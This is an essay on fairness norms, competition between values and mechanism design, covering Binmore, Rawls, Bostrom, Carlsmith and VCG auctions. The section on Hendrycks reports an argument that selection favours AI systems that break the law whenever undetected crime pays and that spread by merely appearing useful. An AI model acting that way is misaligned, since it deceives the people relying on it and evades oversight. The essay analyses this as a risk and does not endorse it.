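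### Binmore on how fairness follows power

People's ordinary sense of fairness may not protect the weak where bargaining fails to. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), the British economist and game theorist Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to settle everyday matters, such as whose turn it is to wash the dishes, and that they balance power rather than replace it.

Binmore starts from a result in game theory called the folk theorem. It applies when people deal with each other indefinitely, care enough about the future and can monitor each other. Any outcome is then stable if it gives each person at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to leave them with as little as possible, because the others can punish anyone who departs from it. Usually a great many outcomes meet this condition, so people need a way to choose one. Binmore thinks fairness evolved for this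 purpose in groups that had no leader to choose for them.

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, gives the model for two people, Adam and Eve. They start from a "state of nature" in which Adam has a and Eve has b. The utilities they can reach together form a convex set, which means that any average of two possible outcomes is also possible. If Adam ends up with x and Eve with y, the outcome is fair when nothing goes to waste and

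(x − a)/v = (y − b)/w.

The numbers v and w are "social indices", which represent how much weight their society gives Adam and Eve in that context. A larger index brings a larger gain. The equation matches psychological experiments in which people divide a surplus in proportion to what they think each person is worth.

The model involves change on three time scales:

- In a single dispute the indices are fixed, and people apply them without much thought.
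- Over a longer period, social evolution changes the indices, as people imitate those who seem successful. The context stays the same, including what each person wants, the state of nature and the outcomes available.
- Over the longest period, biological evolution produces the fairness procedure itself. Binmore thinks it began with families who shared food as insurance against hunger.

His main result concerns the second time scale, over which he argues that social evolution will change the indices until the fair outcome matches the Nash bargaining solution. At that point, w/v is the slope of the line from the state of nature to the Nash solution.

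In the example with a poor bargainer, suppose Eve is the poor one, with the square-root utility, and custom starts by giving each of them 50 units. Eve's gain in utility is then 7.07 and Adam's is 50, so her index is 0.141 times his. The Nash solution gives Adam 67 units and Eve 33, which corresponds to an index for Eve of 0.087 times Adam's. If Binmore is right, her index will fall by nearly 40% relative to Adam's, and both will come to regard a two-to-one split as fair.

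Binmore's result holds only if the context stays fixed for long enough and conditions are what he calls ideal. The fairness rule above also assumes that nobody outside the relationship can enforce an agreement. With outside enforcement, his analysis leads to a utilitarian norm that maximises x/v + y/w, and a larger index then disadvantages its holder. He is also describing everyday dealings, and he doesn't think people's sense of fairness evolved to settle the major problems of a nation state.

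Where the conditions hold, fairness makes no difference to who gets what. It can for a while after circumstances change, because people go on using the old indices, but this doesn't always help the weak. If Adam's ancestors were lords and Eve's were serfs, custom might give him an index three times hers. He would then get 75 of 100 units and she would get 25, even after their bargaining power had become equal and hard bargaining would have given her 50.

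Binmore's best evidence comes from societies that lived entirely by hunting and gathering. Anthropologists found that such societies on several continents had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Binmore says that people usually shared because the others would punish them if they didn't, not out of generosity, and that they hoarded food when they thought they would go unpunished. This fits his theory, since no hunter could overpower the rest of the group, but it would also fit the theory that humans dislike inequality.

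The economist Robert Sugden, who commented on the lecture, doubted that fairness norms have much to do with Nash's formula. At a crossroads, he said, the driver who arrives first usually goes first. This convention probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many situations, not because anybody compared the drivers' welfare. Binmore replied that evolution, as well as rational calculation, can lead to an equilibrium. That is true, but it doesn't show that evolution will pick the outcome given by Nash's formula when many others are also stable. A simple convention such as "first come, first served" could last a long time even if it favoured the weaker side.

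Herbert Gintis, another economist, objected in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* that people are less self-regarding than Binmore supposes. Many will reward cooperation and punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, added that if hunter-gatherers monitored each other well enough for selfish people to cooperate, it is hard to explain why a sense of justice evolved at all. Binmore (2006) replied that if these critics were right, he would have to rewrite substantial parts of his theory, but its essential message would be the same.

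Who is right matters a lot to the weaker party, though. If Eve would rather lose everything than accept 33 units, and Adam knows it, he has to offer her more. Her anger is then a kind of bargaining power, and it could stop the indices from moving all the way.

In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove and colleagues model individuals who can choose their partners, and find that the other partners they might meet automatically determine the proportions of a fair split. In such a market, someone whom many others want as a partner can expect better terms than someone with few alternatives.

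Binmore's theory is descriptive, and he claims no moral authority for his own political hopes. But he warns reformers against telling people how they ought to compare one another's welfare, since nobody will accept a reform as fair if it seems unfair by established custom. He asks what anybody would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times. His warning may be sound tactical advice, but it has no bearing on whether slavery was wrong. A person who thought it was wrong would have had more reason to look for ways to change the custom.

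The theory also raises a problem for the additive theories. Preferences have no natural unit, so a utilitarian may be tempted to use the comparisons people ordinarily make. If power has shaped those comparisons, the sum will favour the powerful even when everybody nominally counts equally.

### Rawls's veil of ignorance

John Rawls rejected bargaining power as a basis for justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He was responding partly to a 1955 lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite about two neighbours, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall. If they both play at once, Luke suffers more than Matthew, so Matthew has the stronger threat. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds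 the noise less, which seems to have nothing to do with who deserves them.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls explains why bargaining advantages should be excluded. He argues that they build up in any society through its history, and that accidents of the past should not affect an agreement on principles for the future. He rules out threats, wealth, political power and natural talents as bases for people's shares. This goes well beyond Gauthier's proviso, which lets A benefit from being able to secure 40 units alone.

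To remove these advantages, Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, wealth, health or intelligence. A person who doesn't know whether she will be A or B can't use A's fallback to get better terms, and she has no reason to favour A. Rawls thought people in this position would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow economic inequalities only with fair equality of opportunity and only where the inequalities benefit the worst-off most. He thought they would reason by "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Under maximin, they would pick 50/50 over 80/20, because the worst position has 50 units instead of 20.

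Harsanyi used the same device to defend utilitarianism. His parties assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility. If every unit is worth the same to everyone, they are indifferent between a 50/50 split and an 80/20 split, since both average 50. If utility is the square root of the units received, the 50/50 split averages 7.07 and the 80/20 split 6.71, so they prefer the equal split. Either way, A's threats no longer bring A a larger share.

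A Hobbesian will object that the veil of ignorance is only imagined, so once it lifts, A has no reason to accept 50 units when A's real power could have secured 80 through bargaining. Rawls appealed to a natural duty to support just institutions, which Binmore calls wishful thinking.

Binmore's use of the folk theorem suggests a better answer. A can secure only 40 units alone, so A gains 10 from an equal split, and other people can hold A to it by refusing to cooperate if A breaks it. If A could secure 60 alone, an equal split would fail because A would do better alone, but a 61/39 split could last, even though Nash's formula gives 80/20. Power therefore limits which agreements can last, but a society doesn't have to choose the one that hard bargaining would produce.

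### Who stands behind the veil

The veil hides each party's power, but the choice of whom the parties represent can affect the result as much as the veil does. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* explains that every prospective citizen has a representative in Rawls's theory of a single society. In his later theory of international justice, the parties represent whole peoples, so a country with a billion inhabitants and one with a hundred thousand each have one representative. Rawls thought these parties would not choose the economic principle he recommended within a society.

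Part of the worry returns when one group multiplies faster than the other. Suppose the gardeners and replicators decide how to use the open field from behind Harsanyi's veil, where each party has an equal chance of being anyone then alive, and getting the field is worth the same to each individual. In generation 0, a party has a 99% chance of being a gardener and chooses the garden. By generation 14 that chance is 0.6%, so the party chooses replication. Harsanyi's veil prevents anyone from gaining by threats, but a group can still gain by growing, so the veil doesn't escape weighting collapse.

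Maximin isn't sensitive to numbers in this way. If a gardener has a well-being of 3 without the field, a replicator has 6 without it, and both do better with it, maximin gives the field to the gardeners in every generation, because another million replicators would not change the well-being of the worst off. But although maximin reduces the reward for making many copies, it creates a reward for making one very miserable being. A replicator could build a single creature whose well-being would be 1 without another replicator and 7 with one, then claim the field on its behalf.

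The parties can't decide who belongs behind the veil, because they would already have to be there to take part in the decision. So the theory needs a criterion from outside the agreement. Rawls mostly had in mind people who can cooperate as members of society over a complete life, and he did not extend his principles of justice to animals, although he thought cruelty to them was wrong. If the criterion is the ability to contribute, beings with nothing to offer are excluded again, much as they are in Gauthier's theory. If it is the ability to suffer, the stray dog and the abandoned baby are included however weak they are, but the theory then relies on a judgement about what matters that doesn't come from any bargain.

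## Whether good values can hold out against competitors

A theory can be in danger of practical collapse even if its standard never changes to suit the winners of competition. If the people who hold it spend time and money on what they value while their rivals spend everything on growth, the world may end up with very little of what those people care about.

### The growth cost of values

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% on it each period. The savers reinvest everything they earn. The spenders spend a fifth of their earnings on things they value for their own sake, such as music or looking after the old, so their wealth grows by 4%.

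| Periods | Spenders' wealth | Savers' wealth | Savers' lead | Spenders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 times | 50% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 131.5 | 2.6 times | 28% |
| 500 | 329 million | 39 billion | 120 times | 0.8% |

After t periods the savers are (1.05/1.04)ᵗ times as rich as the spenders, and this ratio doubles about every 72 periods. After 500 periods the spenders hold only a tiny share of the world's wealth, even though they are 329 million times richer than when they started and nobody has attacked them or taken anything from them.

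Bostrom distinguishes this outcome from the usual one in evolution, where the losers run out of resources and die out. He thinks the milder outcome would still be a disaster if the winners did nothing worthwhile, because they would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the losers could keep their property forever against much stronger neighbours.

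The gap is that large only because the spenders spend more as they get richer. If they instead spent a fixed amount each period, equal to a fifth of their first period's earnings, the savers would never be more than 1.25 times as rich. So protecting one particular forest barely slows a group's growth in the long run, while wanting as many forests as possible keeps slowing it. Some spending may also pay for itself, as when rest and friendship help people work better.

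### Bostrom on why past progress is weak evidence

Competition has gone on for billions of years, and people still dance, tell jokes and look after the sick. Bostrom gives two reasons not to take much comfort from this. One is that observers can only look back on a history that produced observers. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still find an unbroken run of success in their own past.

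His other reason is that humans are poorly adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Because people have few children and take years to raise them, economies have grown faster than populations and incomes have risen. That would end if minds running as computer programs could double their numbers in days.

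Art and play might survive if they helped those who engage in them to impress others. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and some human displays may work in the same way. Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract, and they could prove their abilities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

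Bostrom disputes the free-market argument that no policy is necessary because people who value enjoyable, conscious lives will pay for them. These people's values may change over the generations, and stronger rivals may steal from them. Even if neither happens, a million people may all want such lives to exist in the far future, but each may spend their money on something else because one contribution makes almost no difference.

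He therefore suggests changing what succeeds. For example, a government could tax minds that hand their thinking over to unconscious modules, and use the money to subsidise minds that remain whole. But a single country that did this would, like the spenders, lose ground to countries that did not. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement, and it would need entrenched rules to stay on course. He admits that it could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny.

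### Hendrycks on selection among AIs

Nearly twenty years later, Hendrycks (2023) made a similar argument about artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Its premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, because AI systems differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems spread more widely than others. Selection could also work quickly, since several generations of AI might pass in a few minutes.

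"Selfish" here describes behaviour, not intentions. Male lions that kill other males' cubs need not intend to spread their genes. But a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon become rare, because lions that carried it would have fewer cubs of their own.

Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can obey the law when that is more profitable and break it when undetected crime is more profitable, so firms that use it should do better on average. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

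The comparison shows that scruples reduce an agent's options, but not necessarily its success. Customers and partners may offer better terms to an AI that cannot cheat them, much as Gauthier's constrained maximisers get opportunities that cheats lose. But this works only if people can tell which AIs are honest, and Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can help a system spread. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, and he recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining their actions and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

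### Assadi's three stops

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* sets out more ways to escape. It defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't bad by definition, and competition has changed the world in this way before. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases. Most people probably would not have chosen the change, but nobody could choose for humanity as a whole.

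Competition seems weaker today, and many practices survive even though they put countries at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. This may not last. Technology has changed so fast that selection has had little time to favour the practices best suited to any one stage. If progress slows or stops, selection will have much longer to work.

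Assadi describes three things that could stop competition from deciding the future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants to go. It would have to last, since even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth will support life.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could achieve the same thing without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves.
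- **A strong defensive advantage** would let groups ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, were safe from farmers for as long as no farmers could reach them by sea.

Coordination is difficult even for rational parties. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could save lives by dividing the territory 60/40 instead of fighting, but the favoured country could then use its new strength to demand more. Assadi considers several remedies, such as having each side deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement, or having the two sides jointly build robots that enforce the terms. But a programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it can be to trust jointly written software. Entrants had to write code for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked innocent but helped one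 side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Assadi also gives a method for estimating the danger. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three stops are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

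For example, probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% give a lower bound of 21%. Three equal probabilities would each have to be below about 22% to bring the bound under 1%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, and argues only that people need to be very confident about at least one of the stops to dismiss the possibility.

The result is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But it relies on the assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. If there were a 20% chance that luck or stubborn tradition would prevent one even without the three stops, the bound in the example would fall from 21% to about 17%. It would also fall if humanity might die out first. The bound doesn't measure how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

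### Copying a rival and spending later

A strong defensive advantage would help the spenders only if they still had something to defend when it arrived. They could prepare by reinvesting everything at first, as the savers do. After 500 periods, they would be as rich as the savers and have about 95 times as much to spend on what they value as they would spend in total if they spent a fifth of their earnings all along and the rest at the end.

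Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013. Its general form, now called the strategy-stealing assumption, holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. A utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources as the machine does, then turn them into happy lives at the end.

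The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reply in a talk in July 2025. He distinguished the cases where it fails from ordinary arms races, in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals and would gain from an enforceable agreement. Agreements don't help against a rival that wants the race for its own sake, such as Carlsmith's "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

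Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would let a fleet reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip machine would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, and the utilitarian would rather turn it into happy lives, so they could agree not to burn it. Locusts would burn it and move on, and they would have no interest in a truce. A utilitarian who copied the locusts would keep up with them but would have nothing left for happy lives.

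Carlsmith gave several other cases in which copying may fail. People who refuse to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, and people who care about suffering won't want to copy one that causes a lot of it. People who want to protect frail human bodies have a weakness that rivals without such bodies don't have. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Agents that never stop to reflect may also move faster than those that do, even if they would regret the results.

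Waiting also gives values time to change. If 1% of the copiers' wealth passed to heirs with different aims each period, the wealth still devoted to the original aims would grow by only 3.95% per period. The copiers would fall behind slightly faster than if they had been spending all along. A rival that didn't care what its heirs wanted wouldn't have this problem. After 500 periods of saving, the copiers might also have come to value saving for its own sake, as Hanson expected of people who try to evolve well.

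These cases show only that copying isn't guaranteed to work. Carlsmith conceded that choosing the rival was a little like cheating, because it would be surprising if no possible values had an advantage over one's own. How often good values would lose depends on which rivals actually arise.

His own answer is to prevent or limit the dangerous kinds of competition, for example by banning the creation of locust-like agents. He found this frightening too, and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Controls strong enough to stop every dangerous newcomer might also stop people from learning and experimenting, or make it easier for a tyrant to take over.

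A world of locusts might still have some value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit intelligent enemies, and if every mind capable of that is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith was less hopeful that it would contain much pleasure. By an impartial standard, an outcome can be good even if the standard's supporters lose, so a hedonist who lost everything to locusts would have much less to regret if the locusts enjoyed themselves.

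### Attack and defence in space

Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people told him that defence beats attack in space. Beren Millidge makes a detailed case for defence in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He considers a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one controlling our galaxy and the other Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away.

Lasers powered by a whole galaxy could destroy the Earth in about a millisecond, without warning. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moved at random in the meantime would be very hard to hit. Missiles could steer towards moving targets, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light they would arrive over 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defenders would only have to nudge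 them off course. Invading ships would have to slow down, and their engines would be visible for thousands of years.

Millidge concludes that attackers would usually use more resources than they could hope to gain, so even a machine built to maximize paperclips would end up with more of them by not attacking. But to be this safe, defenders would have to live in billions of scattered, moving habitats and give up the dense structures that allow the fastest thinking. The defenders' advantage also shrinks at shorter distances, and attack and defence are much more evenly matched within a single galaxy.

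*Colder Wars*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues by contrast that the threat of mutual destruction will not keep the peace in space, and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. The disagreement is smaller for young civilizations, because Millidge accepts that a surprise attack could wipe out an unprepared one with few resources. That gives a hostile neighbour a reason to strike early.

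One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage, and therefore estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter also thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that advanced agents could cause vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached, including strongly defended galaxies.

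Even a perfect defence protects only what a group already has. Millidge infers that the first to settle a galaxy will probably keep it, which makes early speed very important. If the savers and spenders were expanding into empty territory that ran out after 100 periods, a perfect defence would fix the spenders' share at 28%. If the territory ran out after 500 periods, their share would be fixed below 1%.

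### Whether competition also produces good values

In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge argued that human values came from competition. Competition can produce variety as well as sameness. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has taken over. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

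Millidge thinks evolution produced kindness too, because cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. A group that works together can defeat the same number of people fighting alone. Affection helps animals find partners who will support them in hard times, and anger makes them punish cheats. Human societies turned such drives into ideas like duty and justice, which they could teach their children. AIs might cooperate even better than humans, since they could share thoughts directly and inspect one another for signs of deception.

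Millidge lists conditions for this, including memory, communication, gains from working together, roughly equal power and limits on what the agents can calculate. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that could might cooperate for centuries without having values in the moral philosopher's sense.

The condition about equal power matters most for the weak. A commenter asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and said that humans' treatment of other animals was not encouraging. Suppose the replicators gain 3 units per period from trading with the gardeners, but would gain 5 per period if they seized the gardens, after losing 100 units in a war. With 2 extra units per period, they would need 50 periods to make up the loss. If they became strong enough to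 lose only 10 units in the war, they would need 5 periods.

Millidge expects long-lived AIs to cooperate more because they will deal with each other for longer. This holds if a victim can retaliate later. But if the victim won't survive, a long life makes conquest more attractive, because the conqueror can enjoy the gains for longer. Millidge also observes that an agent can be stronger than any single rival without being stronger than all of them together. Those rivals may then unite against it, but they have little reason to protect members who add nothing to their strength.

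Other commenters doubted that cooperation of this kind is what people value. One pointed out that an ally who helps only for their own benefit will stop when the benefit ends, while a real friend cares about the other person for that person's sake. Another said that companies keep agreements and guard their reputations, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Natural selection did produce real friendship among humans, but it may not do so again among minds that can easily calculate when to betray each other.

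In the discussion, Millidge accepted that competition does not always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out. This is close to Bostrom's view.

### What losing shows about a value

If the pessimists are right, people who value conscious and enjoyable lives may eventually lose to rivals who don't, but losing wouldn't show that their values were wrong. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its success would not be good, as Huxley would have agreed.

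In the cases above, people win or lose for reasons unrelated to whether their values are correct. Hunter-gatherers lost because farming fed more people from the same land, even though the farmers were less healthy. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them, which doesn't show that it was better than similar ways of life that disappeared on the mainland. The spenders fall behind because they use up 1% of their wealth each period. They would fall behind just as quickly if they spent it on torturing animals instead of playing music or looking after the old.

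Losing can be evidence of bad planning rather than bad values. If the spenders could have saved for longer, or made an agreement with the savers while the two groups were still equal, they made a mistake about how to get what they wanted.

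## Mechanism design as an answer

Bostrom suggests taxing minds that hand their thinking over to unconscious modules and subsidising those that stay whole. This would change what selfish behaviour leads to without making anyone less selfish. Mechanism design is the general study of how to do this. A designer fixes a standard in advance, then looks for rules under which self-interested participants bring about what it recommends. People would still compete, but they would get ahead by serving the standard, so good values would no longer be a handicap.

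### Getting people to report what they want

In mechanism design, the standard is a social choice function, which turns the participants' wants into an outcome. If θᵢ is what participant i wants (i's "type"), the function f selects the outcome x = f(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ). A utilitarian would use the function that always selects the outcome with the greatest total value.

Only the participants know what they want, and they may gain by lying about it. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Someone who values the item at $100 might bid only $70 to get it cheaply. A more cautious bidder who values it at $90 might then win with a bid of $80, so the item would go to the person who values it less.

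A mechanism is a set of rules that turns reports into an outcome. It is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully, and strategy-proof if this holds whatever the others report. The revelation principle means that designers need to consider only incentive-compatible mechanisms. Suppose each bidder in an auction does best by bidding 70% of what the item is worth to them. The designer can instead ask bidders for their true values and multiply each by 0.7 to get the bids. The outcome is the same, and nobody gains by lying, because the rules now make the adjustment that bidders would have made themselves. So if no incentive-compatible mechanism can meet a standard, no other mechanism can either.

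### Paying for the loss one causes

The best-known incentive-compatible mechanism is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It selects the outcome with the greatest total reported value, then charges each participant for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment by i = (highest total value the others could have had without i) − (total value the others get with i present).

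*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) illustrates the payment rule with two items and three bidders. One bidder values the first item at 7, another values the second item at 7, and the third wants only the pair, which they value at 12. The first two win because their combined value is 14. Each pays 5, because their presence reduces the total value the other two bidders get from 12 to 7.

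Nobody can gain by lying. A participant ends up with their own value minus the payment, which works out as

(i's own value) + (the others' reported value) − (what the others could have had without i).

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so i can't change it. Participant i therefore wants to maximise the sum of the first two terms, which the mechanism does if i tells the truth. For this one decision, a completely selfish bidder and a utilitarian want the same outcome.

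This doesn't remove the advantage of being numerous, even when everyone reports their values truthfully. Suppose the gardeners and replicators use VCG to decide about the open field in generation 7, and each individual values its preferred use at one unit of money. Replication wins by 1,280 to 1,000. Removing any one replicator wouldn't change the result, so none of them pays anything. One replicator that valued the field at 1,280 would have had to pay 1,000 for it, but these replicators get it free because there are many of them.

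### One bidder with two names

A bidder can get the same advantage by pretending to be several people. Suppose two items are for sale under VCG. An honest bidder values the pair at 10, a rival values the pair at 8, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid truthfully under their own names, the honest bidder wins and pays 8.

The rival instead enters under two false names, bidding 9 for the first item under one and 9 for the second under the other. These bids total 18, so the false names win. If one of them were absent, the pair would go to the honest bidder and the others would get a value of 10. With it present, they get 9, so each name pays the difference of 1. The rival pays 2 in total for a pair it values at 8 and gains 6, while the total value achieved falls from 10 to 8.

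If the false names each bid 10, they pay nothing. Even someone who valued the pair at 1 could then take it from the honest bidder, and the total value would fall to 1. If two attackers bid this way against each other, each may pay far more than the items are worth to them. But where only some bidders are willing to use false names, VCG rewards that willingness more than valuing the items.

A different payment formula would not solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can be both efficient, in the sense of always achieving the greatest total value, and false-name-proof, meaning that bidders always do best by telling the truth under one name. With numbers filled in, their proof runs as follows:

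1. One bidder values the first item at 10, another values the second item at 10, and a third values only the pair, at 12. An efficient auction gives the items to the first two. Either of them would still win with a value of 3, because 3 + 10 is more than 12, and someone with a value of 3 would refuse to pay more than 3. So the auction can't charge either of them more than 3, or they would claim that their value was 3.
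2. Now one bidder values each item at 10 and both at 20, and the only rival values just the pair, at 12. This bidder could pose as both winners from step 1 and pay at most 6. A false-name-proof auction therefore can't charge more than 6 for the two items.
3. Suppose this bidder actually values each item at 5 and both at 10. An efficient auction should give the pair to the rival, who values it at 12. But the bidder can claim to value each item at 10, win both for at most 6, and come out at least 4 ahead.

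VCG is still false-name-proof when the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces a bidder's demand for another. Identical units of a good are substitutes if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. But Conitzer and Yokoo point out that sellers often auction items together because buyers want them in combination.

A seller can also give up some efficiency. The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest price. This works well for the bidders with values of 10 and 8, but in the earlier example it would sell both items to the bidder who valued them at 12, when two people could have had a combined value of 14. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the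 greatest possible value in the worst case, which is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine. Ordinary VCG may do reasonably well in practice, even with false names, if the bidders settle into stable strategies.

### What voting rules can do

VCG relies on payments, which many collective decisions don't involve. Without them, honesty is harder to secure. A voter whose favourite has no chance may claim to prefer the second-best candidate in order to stop the worst. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every strategy-proof voting rule makes one voter a dictator, whose favourite always wins, if at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance.

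An impartial rule can't have such a dictator, because the result would change if the dictator swapped places with another voter. So any impartial rule of this kind sometimes rewards lying. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and voters need to know a good deal about the other votes to gain by lying. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, and majority rule is then strategy-proof. Majority rule can also be strategy-proof with more options if they lie along a single line, such as possible tax rates, and every voter prefers options closer to their own ideal.

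Majority rule doesn't protect against false names, though, because anyone who can vote often enough can win. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which voting rules do. He required that no voter gains by casting extra votes or by staying at home, and that the rule treats all the options alike. The best such rule draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers. If the voters disagree, it tosses a coin. For example, if 100 people prefer one option and one person prefers the other, each option has a 50% chance.

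This rule removes any reward for multiplying, because the replicators would have the same 50% chance of getting the open field in generation 14 as in generation 0. But they have that chance even when there are only ten of them against a thousand gardeners. A designer who can't tell whether a thousand names belong to a thousand voters or to one has to ignore numbers altogether, even when they ought to matter.

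One of the less drastic remedies Conitzer and Yokoo describe relies on the fact that creating a new name usually takes a little time or money. Suppose a tie gives each side a 50% chance of winning, and each vote by which a side leads raises its chance by one percentage point, up to 100%. An extra vote is then worth at most a hundredth of the value of winning, so nobody will create a new name to cast one if the time or money it takes is worth more than that. In a large election the winner usually leads by more than 50 votes, so the result is nearly always the same as under majority rule.

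Another remedy is to check only some of the voters, an approach that Conitzer develops in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*. If option A leads by 600 votes to 400, officials need to check only 401 of A's supporters. If all 401 are different people, A has more real supporters than B could have. If some don't respond, the officials remove those votes and start again.

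### Copies among the candidates

Copying can also distort an election when the copies are candidates instead of voters. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age twelve against a girl called Michelle. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost 23 to 13 if he had not nominated Charlotte.

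Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, if an outsider wins, which outsider it is.

Clones hurt each other under ordinary voting by splitting the vote, but they can help each other under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate a point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. Suppose B's party also nominates B′, whom everybody ranks just below B. A now gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

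Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, compares the candidates two at a time. It accepts the result with the largest majority first, then the next largest, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. The rule is independent of clones in nearly all cases, and Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, found a tie-breaking method that covers the rest.

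So a rule can remove the advantage of copying candidates without checking who they are. Every voter ranks clones next to each other, so the ballots contain evidence of the copying. They contain no similar evidence about voters, because a thousand identical ballots may come from one person with a thousand names or from a thousand people who agree. Ranked pairs therefore doesn't help the gardeners. With only two uses for the field, it is the same as majority rule, and the replicators win in generation 7.

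### Quadratic voting and funding

Majority rule also doesn't account for how much people care. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes with a budget of credits, and V votes cost V² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, people who care twice as much about an issue tend to buy about twice as many votes. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proved that, under standard assumptions, this leads to nearly optimal decisions in large populations.

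One assumption is that each person has only one account. Someone who divides w credits equally between n accounts gets n × √(w/n) = √(nw) votes, which is √n times as many as they would get from one account. For example, 10,000 credits buy 100 votes in one account but 1,000 votes when split equally between 100 accounts.

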